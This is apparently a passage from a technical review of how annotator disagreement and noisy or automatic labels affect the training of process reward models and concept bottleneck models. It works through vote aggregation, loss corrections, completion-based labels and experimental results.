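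The researchers checked 450 step labels from 150 such solutions by hand and corrected 46 of them (10.2%). This rate measures how often people overruled an existing label, and people who start from a proposed label tend to keep it when in doubt. Two people labelling from scratch might well disagree more often.

Gan and colleagues produced their training labels automatically with two methods. One checks how often solutions continued from a given step succeed, and the other asks a language model whether the step is valid. The methods agreed on every step in only 23,100 of 55,200 solutions. Each solution has three steps, so they agreed on at most about 81% of all steps.

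A related task is to find the step that made an agent fail. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a long task, sometimes with other models. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators first worked independently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step caused the failure. Language models also disagree. *ReCast* (2026) asked three of them to name the root cause in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed in 51% of runs, two agreed in 23%, and the remaining 26% went to people for review.

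Some of this disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. The annotation guide in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tells annotators to choose the most serious mistake if several agents made one, and explicitly allows "some subjectivity". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure, from the origin, where the run first went off course in a way that led to the failure. Suppose an agent copies a date wrongly at step 3, then ignores a warning about the date at step 9. One annotator could name step 3 and another step 9 even if they agree about what happened.

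Agreement also varies with the kind of step. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) studied a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Two language models, QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7, rated 500 samples using the same rubric. Their kappa was 0.82 for steps that give the answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps that only reason, with 0.61 overall. These figures do not directly measure agreement among human experts. In a separate check of 50 solutions, members of the research team agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps, but Kim and colleagues do not break this figure down by type of step.

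The models were given the correct answer in the labelling prompt, so they could judge an answer step mostly by comparing the two. To judge a reasoning step, they had to decide whether it added something new and useful. In this case, the step labels were most reliable where an outcome check could have replaced them. The 0.12 figure is imprecise because only about a tenth of the audit concerned reasoning steps.

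### Rules that create or remove disagreement

Two annotators who agree about a solution can still label its steps differently if they follow different rules. Dataset designers differ most visibly on how to label steps after the first error. Suppose step 3 of a six-step solution calculates x = 2 when the right value is 3. Steps 4 and 5 use the wrong value in otherwise valid algebra, and step 6 does a separate calculation correctly.

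| Rule | Labels for the six steps |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 1 and 2 correct, 3 to 6 incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues | 1 and 2 correct, 3 incorrect, 4 to 6 unlabelled |
| Zheng and colleagues | First error at step 3, no separate labels |
| Pandit and colleagues | 1, 2 and 6 correct, 3 to 5 incorrect |

Kim and colleagues keep judging each step after an error, because a search agent can recover. Their rubric rates a sensible new search after a failed one as good, whereas it would be incorrect under the rule used by Uesato and colleagues.

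The labelling rule also changes the measured agreement. Suppose two annotators place the first error of a ten-step solution at step 4 and step 6. If the label is the position of the first error, they disagree completely. If every later step counts as incorrect, they agree on eight steps out of ten. If labelling stops at the first error, both annotators have labelled only the first four steps, and they agree on three of them. The same disagreement therefore gives 0%, 80% or 75% agreement, so trainers need to check the rule before comparing such figures across datasets.

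Step boundaries have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put a blank line after almost every sentence, while others wrote long paragraphs containing several arguments. They had a language model redivide all the solutions into steps of more consistent size. Longer steps tend to raise agreement on where an error is, because annotators who point to neighbouring sentences may be pointing to the same step. But they also make the label less precise. Boundaries can also create trivial disputes, as with the blank line that one of Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked as a mistake.

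Annotators also need to know whether "incorrect" includes "unhelpful". In PRM800K, a correct step that makes no progress is neutral. In *PRO-Step*, a step that only restates the question is bad. *MedPRMBench* counts unnecessary work as an error, such as recommending an MRI scan for a clear case of appendicitis. Leading language models averaged 64.5% on solutions containing such redundant steps, compared with 70.4% overall, on a score that combines detecting wrong steps with accepting correct ones. They may have missed the redundancy or judged a true statement to be correct.

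For PRM800K, it hardly mattered whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, scoring each solution by the product of its step scores. They got 78.2% of problems right when neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% when they counted as negative. The choice could matter more in reinforcement learning, where rewarding neutral steps could train a model to write more of them. Asking annotators separately whether a step is true and whether it helps would avoid the problem. Each question would then have its own kappa and could have its own weight w_j.

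Omissions are harder to label because there may be no step that contains them. In their instructions, Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this for proofs that overlook a whole case. In medicine, if the reasoning never asks about allergies, one annotator might mark the step where the question should have come, and another might mark the step that prescribes the drug. The PRM trained on *MedPRMBench* detected 97.5% of steps with wrong quantities but only 53.4% of those with missing prerequisites. Unclear placement may contribute to this gap, although a missing step is also harder to notice.

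Discussing definitions in advance can remove some disagreement. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators sorted model failures by what an analysis of their causes had shown. They agreed on 71.4% of one set of 21 cases before discussing the categories, and on 88.2% of cases overall afterwards. The first figure has a 95% interval from 50% to 86%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

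### What happens to the disputed items

Most of these projects end up with one label per step, and how they choose it determines what a model can learn. Zheng and colleagues dropped solutions on which no three experts agreed. More than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept had at least one dissenting expert, and about a quarter had two. A dataset that records only the final label makes these disputed solutions look as certain as the unanimous ones.

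Dropping disputed solutions also makes a test easier. Suppose a PRM is right on 90% of the solutions that experts agree on, but only 50% of the disputed ones, which is chance level. If 30% of solutions are disputed, its accuracy is 78% on the full set and 90% on a test that leaves them out. In reinforcement learning, the PRM has to score whatever the model writes, including the kind of step that annotators could not agree on.

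In ProcessBench, experts needed more opinions to agree on flawed solutions than on sound ones, so flawed solutions were probably more likely to be dropped for lack of agreement. Zheng and colleagues may therefore understate the shares of right answers that have flawed steps. The errors in the remaining solutions will also be more obvious than those in a typical flawed solution.

*MedPRMBench* accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and excluded 1,600 solutions whose corrections failed that vote. Some of those corrections were surely mistakes, but others may have caught something the models missed. Those would have been the most valuable labels, since a PRM trained on the rest learns mainly what language models can already confirm. The published data include the physicians' original annotations, so other researchers can undo the filtering.

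Gan and colleagues lost even more, keeping 42% of solutions, because their rule discarded a whole solution if the two automatic methods disagreed on any step. Such a rule also removes long solutions more often than short ones. If two labellers agree on 90% of steps and their disagreements are independent, they agree on every step in 73% of three-step solutions but only 35% of ten-step ones.

Annotators can instead discuss disputed cases until they agree, as in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. This keeps the difficult cases in the data, and discussion can correct real oversights. But the final labels are all unanimous, so a trainer can't tell from them which cases were difficult, and a persuasive or senior annotator may have decided some of them. Keeping each annotator's first answer alongside the final label takes almost no extra work and lets a trainer measure agreement and give disputed steps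 less weight later.

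## Training a step scorer from disputed or automatic labels

To build a process reward model (PRM), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took a language model trained on mathematics and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs, at the end of each step, a probability r that the step is correct. Training with yes-or-no labels then minimises the cross-entropy loss

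−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

where the target y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. For steps that look alike to the model, this loss is lowest when r equals their average target, so a PRM also learns any consistent bias in its targets. When experts disagree about a step, developers have to turn several votes into one target. They can also do without experts and calculate the target from final answers.

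### Combining conflicting votes

Suppose annotators A, B and C check the same 1,000 steps, 200 of which are faulty. A and B each flag 80% of the faulty steps and 10% of the sound ones. C has a much lower threshold and flags 95% of the faulty steps and 60% of the sound ones. If their mistakes are independent, the expected counts are:

| Who flags the step | Steps | Truly faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
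| All three | 126 | 122 | 96% |
| A and B only | 10 | 6 | 67% |
| C and one of the others | 147 | 61 | 41% |
| A alone or B alone | 61 | 3 | 5% |
| C alone | 396 | 8 | 2% |
| Nobody | 260 | 0 | 0.2% |

A majority vote labels 283 steps faulty, but a third of them are sound. C flags so many steps that a single mistaken flag from A or B is often enough for a majority. The majority label is wrong on 106 steps, while A alone would be wrong on 120, so paying two more annotators reduced the number of wrong labels by only 14.

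Discarding every step without a unanimous vote leaves 386 steps, and nearly 99% of their labels are correct. But it also removes 78 of the 200 faulty steps and raises the share of faulty steps from 20% to 32%. The PRM would train on too high a share of faulty steps and on no contested steps.

Soft labeling keeps every step and uses the share of votes that flag it as the target. In this example the average target is 38%, almost twice the true rate of faults. The 396 steps that only C flags get a target of 33%, although only 2% of them are faulty. Soft labels therefore pass C's low threshold for flagging on to the scorer.

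Even when all raters have the same threshold, vote shares can be poor estimates of the probability that a label is correct. With balanced labels and three raters who are each right 82% of the time, a two-to-one majority is right in 82% of cases, but the soft label gives it only 67%. Vote shares are the natural target when a step has no settled answer and the model should learn how raters' opinions are split. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for them because, when annotators disagree systematically, the distribution of votes describes human judgement better than any single vote. That is true, but the distribution also depends on who did the labelling.

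Experiments with soft labels have had mixed results. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, soft labels raised the share of unstated-premise arguments that a model detected from 0.608 to 0.706. Annotators disagreed most about these arguments, and majority voting had labeled many of them "none". The two models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not account for the whole gain. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared majority labels with soft labels and with models of individual annotators for detecting sexism in Arabic comments. None of its 16 comparisons showed a clear change in overall accuracy (macro-F1).

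When each item has only a few votes, drawing one at random as the label each time the model sees the item may work better than training on the vote shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) proves that the two methods have the same expected loss. But on a set of small photographs, drawing votes at random worked better when there were only a few votes per image, and equally well when there were many.

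### Estimating each rater's threshold

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates the raters' error rates and the true labels together. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) traces the model's origin to the problem of combining doctors' diagnoses. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true category. The model assumes that these rates are constant and that, given the true label, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

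If the rates are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a step is faulty. For a step that A and C flag but B does not, multiply the overall rate of faults by the chance of each vote:

- faulty: 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.0304
- sound: 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.0432

If exactly two of the three flag a step, the probability of a fault is 0.0304 / (0.0304 + 0.0432), or 41%. The probability rises to 96% if all three flag it, but majority voting treats both cases the same.

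In practice nobody knows the rates at the start. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of videos labelled for students' engagement, used a simple loop to find them:

1. Guess the true labels from the votes.
2. Calculate each rater's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The first pass starts from the majority labels in the example and estimates that C flags 55% of sound steps, while A and B flag 4%. The probability for steps flagged by C and one other rater is then 77%. Further passes slowly lower it towards the correct 41%.

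Rounding the final probabilities to yes or no gives 80 wrong labels, compared with 106 for majority voting. The rounded labels mark 136 steps as faulty, and only 8 of those are sound, but they miss 72 faulty steps, compared with 11 for majority voting. A developer who cares more about missed faults than false alarms could therefore prefer the majority label. Using the unrounded probability as the target y avoids making that choice during labelling.

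*Truth Inference at Scale* also describes a simpler variant with a single accuracy for each rater, but the full confusion matrix matters here. C is right on 51% of steps, so the simpler variant would give C's votes almost no weight and miss that C's rare "sound" verdicts are highly informative. When exactly one of A and B flags a step, the probability of a fault is 41% if C also flags it and 5% if C calls it sound. However, larger matrices need more data, and *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) reports that the original model can overfit.

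*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the Dawid–Skene model with majority voting in two settings. When most raters answer carelessly, the model can identify the few experts, whom a majority would outvote. But when there are two types of item and some raters are experts on only one type, the model gives those raters too much weight on the other type, and majority voting does better. This could easily happen in mathematics if one annotator is good at algebra and another at geometry.

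The Dawid–Skene model also cannot establish whose standard is right. In the mouth-lesion study by Mahmood and colleagues, assessors 1 and 2 nearly always agreed on dividing cells, while assessor 3 marked almost every lesion. The model would treat the first two assessors' shared standard as the truth because they agree. If two annotators overlook the same subtle flaw and a more careful one catches it, the model will lower the careful annotator's estimated reliability. Only outcomes or an agreed definition can correct this.

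### Correcting the loss

Voting needs several labels per step, but labelling more steps once each is often a better use of the budget. Developers can estimate a rater's error rates from a smaller sample of steps that several raters labelled, then use those rates to correct the loss on the rater's other labels.

The correction by Natarajan and colleagues also works for raters who make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let s be the share of faulty steps a rater flags and f the share of sound steps the same rater flags. Let ℓ_F be the loss if the step is faulty and ℓ_S the loss if it is sound. The corrected loss is

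- for a flagged step: [ (1 − f) ℓ_F − (1 − s) ℓ_S ] / (s − f)
- for an unflagged step: [ s ℓ_S − f ℓ_F ] / (s − f)

For C, this gives 1.14 ℓ_F − 0.14 ℓ_S for a flag and 2.71 ℓ_S − 1.71 ℓ_F for no flag. A flag from C has little effect because C flags most steps, while a missing flag has a large one. Averaged over C's mistakes, the result equals the loss on clean labels.

The correction again increases variance. If the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the two corrected values differ by 1/(s − f), which is 1.4 for A and 2.9 for C. As s approaches f, the label becomes uninformative and this difference grows without limit.

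Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this method to any number of categories and compared it with a "forward" correction, which avoids the division by adjusting the scorer's prediction instead. If the scorer predicts a fault with probability p, C should flag the step with probability 0.95p + 0.60(1 − p), and training compares that number with whether C flagged the step. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same best scorer as clean labels would. The forward correction also worked better than the division in their experiments.

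Both versions again depend on good estimates of the error rates, which the Dawid–Skene model can provide. But using one error rate per rater is a simplification, because people miss subtle flaws far more often than obvious ones.

### Labels calculated from final answers

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced annotators with repeated sampling. They cut a solution off after a step and had a language model, the completer, finish it N times. The soft estimate for the step is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard estimate is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise. Researchers call both Monte Carlo labels because they come from random sampling.

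Suppose a jacket costs $80, with a 15% discount and $5 for delivery, so the right answer is $73. A solution contains a slip in its second step, and the completer finishes it eight times from each point:

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The discount is 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 2. The price is 80 − 12 = 78 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | incorrect |
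| 3. The total is 78 + 5 = 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | incorrect, or unlabelled after the first error |

In two completions, the model corrected 80 − 12 to 68 and recovered, so the hard label places the first error one step too late.

These labels measure the chance that this completer will succeed from this point, which is different from whether the step is correct. They can therefore mislabel both wrong and correct steps. Suppose the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time. With N = 8, at least one completion will succeed 57% of the time, so the wrong step usually gets a hard label of 1. Now take a correct step in a problem so hard that the completer finishes it only 10% of the time. All eight completions will fail 43% of the time, giving the correct step a 0. The two steps have the same distribution of labels, so no cutoff can separate them.

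Increasing N does not solve the problem. At N = 32, the correct step would almost always get the right hard label, but the wrong step would get a 1 about 97% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N increased. Soft labels moved closer to the human judgements as N increased, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

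Soft labels from eight completions are also imprecise. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points. This matters for labels based on how a step changes the chance of success, which Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested in *StepWiser*. Such labels can distinguish a step that raises the chance from 10% to 50% from one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, while a hard label treats both the same. But detecting the fall from 60% to 55% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 1,500 completions from before the step and another 1,500 from after it.

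Even at N = 8, a 16-step solution needs 128 sampled completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that reduces this number. The search tests the middle step, then the middle of whichever half should contain the first error, and so needs only about four tests, or 32 completions. It works if success is possible before the first error and impossible afterwards. If the model often recovers from mistakes, the search can continue in the wrong half.

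### Sampled, model-judged and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from three sources. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using eight completions per step and once using a larger language model as the judge. The human labels came from PRM800K, which is smaller and covers different solutions.

They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and sound solutions. They also used each PRM to choose the best of eight solutions and scored only whether the chosen answer was right.

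| Source of labels | F1, grade school (GSM8K) | First errors found, olympiad level (Omni-MATH) | Sound solutions accepted, olympiad level | Average F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 74.0 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Completion-based labels were best on easy problems, where the completer nearly always finishes a correct solution. On olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on them rejected almost half of the sound solutions, as one would expect if it had learned that steps in hard problems tend to fail. Human labels did best overall, with less than a third as many examples. Part of their advantage may come from a shared labeling convention, because people also labeled ProcessBench and used a similar rule about first errors.

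The order is reversed in the last column, but the differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A PRM that rejects these solutions loses points on a test that checks only answers. On 259 olympiad-level solutions with right answers and flawed steps, a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found 1.2% of the errors, while one trained on human labels found 28.2%.

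Some PRMs have largely turned into answer checkers. For four public ones, including the original Math-Shepherd model, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Developers also have to combine step scores differently depending on what the scores estimate. Multiplying them makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. If each instead estimates the chance of eventual success, multiplying them counts the same risk again at every step, and using the last score works better.

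Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the completion-based labels and the model judge's labels put the first error at the same step. About 40% survived this consensus filter. A PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the completion-based labels. A final version, trained on about 1.5 million filtered examples, reached an average F1 of 73.5. On olympiad-level problems, it found 56.0% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

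The filter works because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. If completions mislabel 25% of steps and the judge independently mislabels 15%, they agree on 67.5% of steps, and only 5.6% of the agreed labels are wrong. In practice the mistakes are not fully independent, especially when both models come from the same family, as they did here. The filter also removes disputed cases, which has the same drawbacks as discarding split votes. A model judge also tends to miss certain kinds of error. *SCAN* (2025) describes labelling with a large model as distilling its ability to detect errors into a smaller scorer, which will probably miss the same kinds.

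Once the data were filtered, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. A soft label of 0.4 on a correct step trains the PRM to score the step as doubtful, when only the rest of the problem was difficult. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one successful completion to label a step correct, and each increase made the PRM worse. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), however, finds that steps with very few successful completions behave like mislabelled ones when training treats them as correct. Both results make sense if such steps are a mixture of correct steps in hard problems and mistakes that the completer happened to repair. It may be best to leave these steps out or have people label them.

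### Cleaning automatic labels

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair completion-based labels instead of discarding them in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. A language model reads every completion that reached the right answer and checks whether the completion explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the jacket example, both successes after step 2 would become failures, and the hard label would change from 1 to 0. For one completer, this raised the labels' accuracy against human judgements from 61.0% to 68.2%, but many labels were still wrong.

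Next, they trained a PRM on the repaired labels and replaced a label with the PRM's score whenever the two differed by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a step labelled 1 but scored 0.6 would be relabelled 0.6, while one scored 0.8 would keep its label. They repeated this with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the general approach of mixing labels with a model's predictions "label refurbishment".

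Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the repair and 57.4 after the revisions. In one example, about the prime factors of 10,101, the original PRM gave 89 out of 100 to a step that wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime, while the final PRM gave it 36. In another, the score for a correct conversion from base 3 rose from 40 to 89.

The final average is close to the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, but the errors still differ. On olympiad-level problems, the PRM of Xie and colleagues accepted 61.9% of sound solutions, compared with 86.3% for the one trained on human labels. Cleaning removed many false approvals, but the PRM still often rejected correct work on hard problems.

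Revising labels in this way is also risky when the labels come from experts who disagree. It assumes that when the scorer's output differs sharply from a label, the label is usually wrong. If most annotators apply a lax threshold, the scorer will learn it and then overwrite the labels of the stricter minority.

Another way to avoid disputes is to train without any labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and measured the probability a language model assigned to those signs. They scored several solutions together, so that earlier judgements served as examples for later ones, and trained a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score. On olympiad-level problems, this raised F1 to 39.8, from 26.6 when the same language model judged solutions one at a time.

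When used to pick the best of eight solutions, this PRM was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained the same way on human labels. Nearly every PRM tested scored between 60% and 61%, so the test hardly distinguishes them. Without labels, the method also has no outside check on the language model's judgments. For example, Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score could be very high when every solution was assigned the same error position, regardless of where the errors really were, and they had to correct for this.

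### When both kinds of label help

Human and completion-based labels fail in different situations:

| Situation | Human step label | Label from completions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step that the model later repairs | Usually "incorrect" | Often "correct" |
| Correct step in a problem the model rarely solves | Usually "correct" | Often "incorrect" |
| Subtle flaw that does not change the answer | Raters often disagree | Usually "correct" |
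| Missing safety question that rarely affects the answer | Depends on the agreed standard | Usually "correct" |
| Stronger model writes the completions | No change | Can change |

The most direct test of combining them comes from Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks reasoning that was valid so far (α), and that it repairs reasoning that already contained an error (β). If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

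p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

Suppose the reasoning so far is valid with probability p = 0.95, and the next step has a break probability of α = 0.8 and a repair probability of β = 0. The probability of valid reasoning falls to 0.19. If the step after that has α = 0.05 and β = 0.7, it rises to 0.75. Step labels train these intermediate probabilities directly, while the outcome label directly trains only the last one. But the last probability depends on all the earlier ones, so a right answer also pushes the model to lower its estimates of breaks or raise its estimates of repairs. A few step labels can be used to determine which change is appropriate, which is impossible from the outcome alone.

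The researchers took step labels from a fifth of PRM800K and used three outcome-labeled solutions for each step-labeled one. They weighted the two losses equally. The table also includes beam search, in which the PRM scores partial solutions and the model continues only the best ones.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of N | Right answers, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0% | 59.7% |
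| Outcomes only | 56.2 | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4% | 72.2% |

Training on both step and outcome labels clearly helped to locate errors and guide a search, but outcome labels alone did almost as well for choosing among finished solutions. The connection between steps also mattered, since F1 fell from 65.8 to 61.8 when Gan, Zhou and colleagues stopped the outcome loss from training earlier steps. A simpler PRM that added an outcome loss only at the final step chose the right answer 73.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for another PRM trained on outcomes alone.

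These outcome labels were cleaner than ordinary ones because a language model had already filtered the data to reduce cases where a right answer came with invalid reasoning. The gain in locating errors might be smaller with raw answer checks. The experiment also left out four fifths of the available step labels, and using more of them might have narrowed the gap.

Combining the two therefore makes most sense when reliable step labels are scarce, outcomes are plentiful and the completer solves a reasonable share of the problems. Physicians' corrections of automatic labels had a similar benefit in *MedPRMBench*. When the answer is right but the steps contain subtle flaws, however, more outcome labels mostly add approvals of the flawed steps. In those cases, developers need several human judgements per step and an agreed standard.

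Completion-based labels are weakest where a random guess is often right. If the only answers are "melanoma" and "not melanoma", and the completer guesses at random, at least one of eight completions will be right 99.6% of the time. Nearly every step would get a hard label of 1, even one that describes a feature not in the image.

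## Weighting expert features against the diagnosis in supervised models

Developers who train on experts' diagnostic features often use a concept bottleneck model. It predicts the features from the image and then the diagnosis from those features alone, so a badly learned feature can lead directly to a wrong diagnosis.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues divide the model into a feature predictor g, which turns an image x into feature values, and an answer predictor f, which turns feature values into an answer. They compared three training schemes:

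- In independent training, g learns to predict the experts' feature labels, and f learns to predict the answer from those same labels. Only when the model is in use does f receive g's predictions instead.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising a weighted sum.

With every w_j equal to 1, the combined objective for one image with answer label y and feature labels c_j becomes

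L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C,j(g_j(x), c_j)

When λ is near zero, the features may stop matching the concepts they are named after. A very large λ amounts to sequential training, in which g also copies the experts' mistakes. At values in between, training on the diagnosis can move a feature away from the expert's label when that improves the prediction. This is useful if the label is wrong, but the feature may then no longer mean what its name suggests.

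### Early results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people who had or were at risk of osteoarthritis. The model predicted ten features describing bone spurs, narrowing of the joint and hardening of the bone, and used them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 features such as wing colour. The table gives the root-mean-square error for knees, in grades, and the share of wrong answers for birds.

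| Training | Knee grade error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Answer only | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Answer, with features as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Feature labels helped on the knee task, where a sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match a model trained on the answer alone. On the bird task, every bottleneck was less accurate than the ordinary model. But when each species appeared against a different kind of background than in training, the joint bottleneck was wrong 48.2% of the time and the ordinary model 62.7%, because the ordinary model had relied more on the background.

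The chosen λ was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. The sum has ten feature terms for knees and 112 for birds, so the total weight on features was 10 for knees and 1.12 for birds, a smaller gap than between the λ values. The two tasks also used different loss functions, which is another reason not to copy a λ from one dataset to another.

Koh and colleagues also trained a knee-grading model with λ = 0.01. When they replaced its feature predictions with the radiologists' labels, its grades became slightly worse, so its features no longer closely matched their names. In the bottlenecks with better-aligned features, replacing two predictions reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A trainer can use the same substitution to check whether λ is too small.

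The knee data favour feature labels in ways that data with biopsy-based diagnoses would not. Radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so the grade is partly a summary of them. They also recorded most of the features only for people who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the dataset contains zeros for everyone else. A non-zero label therefore gives some information about the grade regardless of what the X-ray shows. A single reader recorded every feature except joint narrowing, so the data do not show how much radiologists would have disagreed about those features.

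### How noise removes the benefit

Koh and colleagues also worked out when feature labels should help if all relationships are linear. The input has d independent, normally distributed components. Each of the k features is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a linear function of the features plus noise with variance σ_Y². The excess error of a model is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction from the input. With growing amounts of data, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a model trained only on answers, is at most

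((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The bottleneck has an advantage because it fits only k numbers to the noisy answers, while the ordinary model fits d. With k = 10 features, d = 1,000 input components and σ_Y² = 1, the ratio is 0.01 if the features have no noise, 0.51 if σ_C² is 1, and 0.90 if σ_C² is 9. The advantage shrinks as the features get noisier, but the ratio never exceeds 1, so according to this formula the bottleneck never does worse than the ordinary model.

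That conclusion does not apply to disputed labels, because σ_C² represents real variation in the features, not rating error. The image does not show this variation, which could be a bone spur hidden behind another bone, but the label records it correctly and the answer depends on it. By contrast, if a radiologist records a spur that is not there, the patient's disease does not change.

Suppose instead that the features follow exactly from the input, but raters add random errors with variance τ² to the labels. Independent training then goes wrong however much data there is, because f learns from unreliable labels and gives the features too little weight. If the rating errors vary as much as the features themselves, the weights come out half as large as they should be. Sequential training avoids this, since random errors largely average out in g's predictions. If g and f learn from separate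 datasets of equal size, the same kind of calculation gives a ratio of

k/d + (1 − k/d) τ²/σ_Y²

| Noise variance | Noise that the answer inherits (bound) | Rating error, sequential training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 8.92 |

Rating errors as large as the noise in the answer eliminate the benefit, and larger errors make the bottleneck model worse than one that ignores the features. Feature labels are therefore most useful when the answer is hard to predict from the features, and least useful when the answer is precise but the raters make large errors. This comparison assumes equal numbers of feature and answer labels. If answers are scarce and features are cheap to label, noisier features can still be worth using.

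### Randomly flipped feature labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiments on wrong feature labels in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, using the same bird photographs. They flipped each feature label with a fixed probability, and in some runs also changed species labels at the same rate. Flipping the feature labels alone did almost as much damage as corrupting both.

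The table shows how accuracy fell. Its last two columns are calculated for a feature present in one image in ten, about the average in this dataset.

| Labels flipped | Species accuracy | "Present" labels that are wrong | Kappa of two such raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 57.7% | 50% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 50.4% | 69% | 0.17 |
| 30% | about 23% | 79% | 0.06 |
| 40% | 4.0% | 86% | 0.01 |

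Flipping 10% of labels caused a drop of 16.6 percentage points. The drop is large because most features are absent from most birds, so the flips produce as many false "present" labels as there are true ones left. The collapse to 4.0% is a poor guide to medicine, because two raters with 40% random errors would hardly agree at all. The 10% row is closer to real disputes, because its kappa is similar to that of dermatologists judging irregular globules.

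The loss of accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of the features. Park and colleagues call these features susceptible, meaning that their accuracy fell by more than the average. That definition guarantees some gap between the two groups, but the gap was large. With 20% of labels flipped, the model predicted 66.5% of susceptible features correctly and 99.0% of the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five features that most influenced the answer were all susceptible.

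Accuracy was far less sensitive to noise on a second dataset, which had 50 kinds of animal and 85 features. It fell from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% noise and to about 77% with 30%, then dropped to 41.9% with 40%. Telling a zebra from a whale requires fewer correct features than telling apart two species of sparrow, which probably explains much of the difference.

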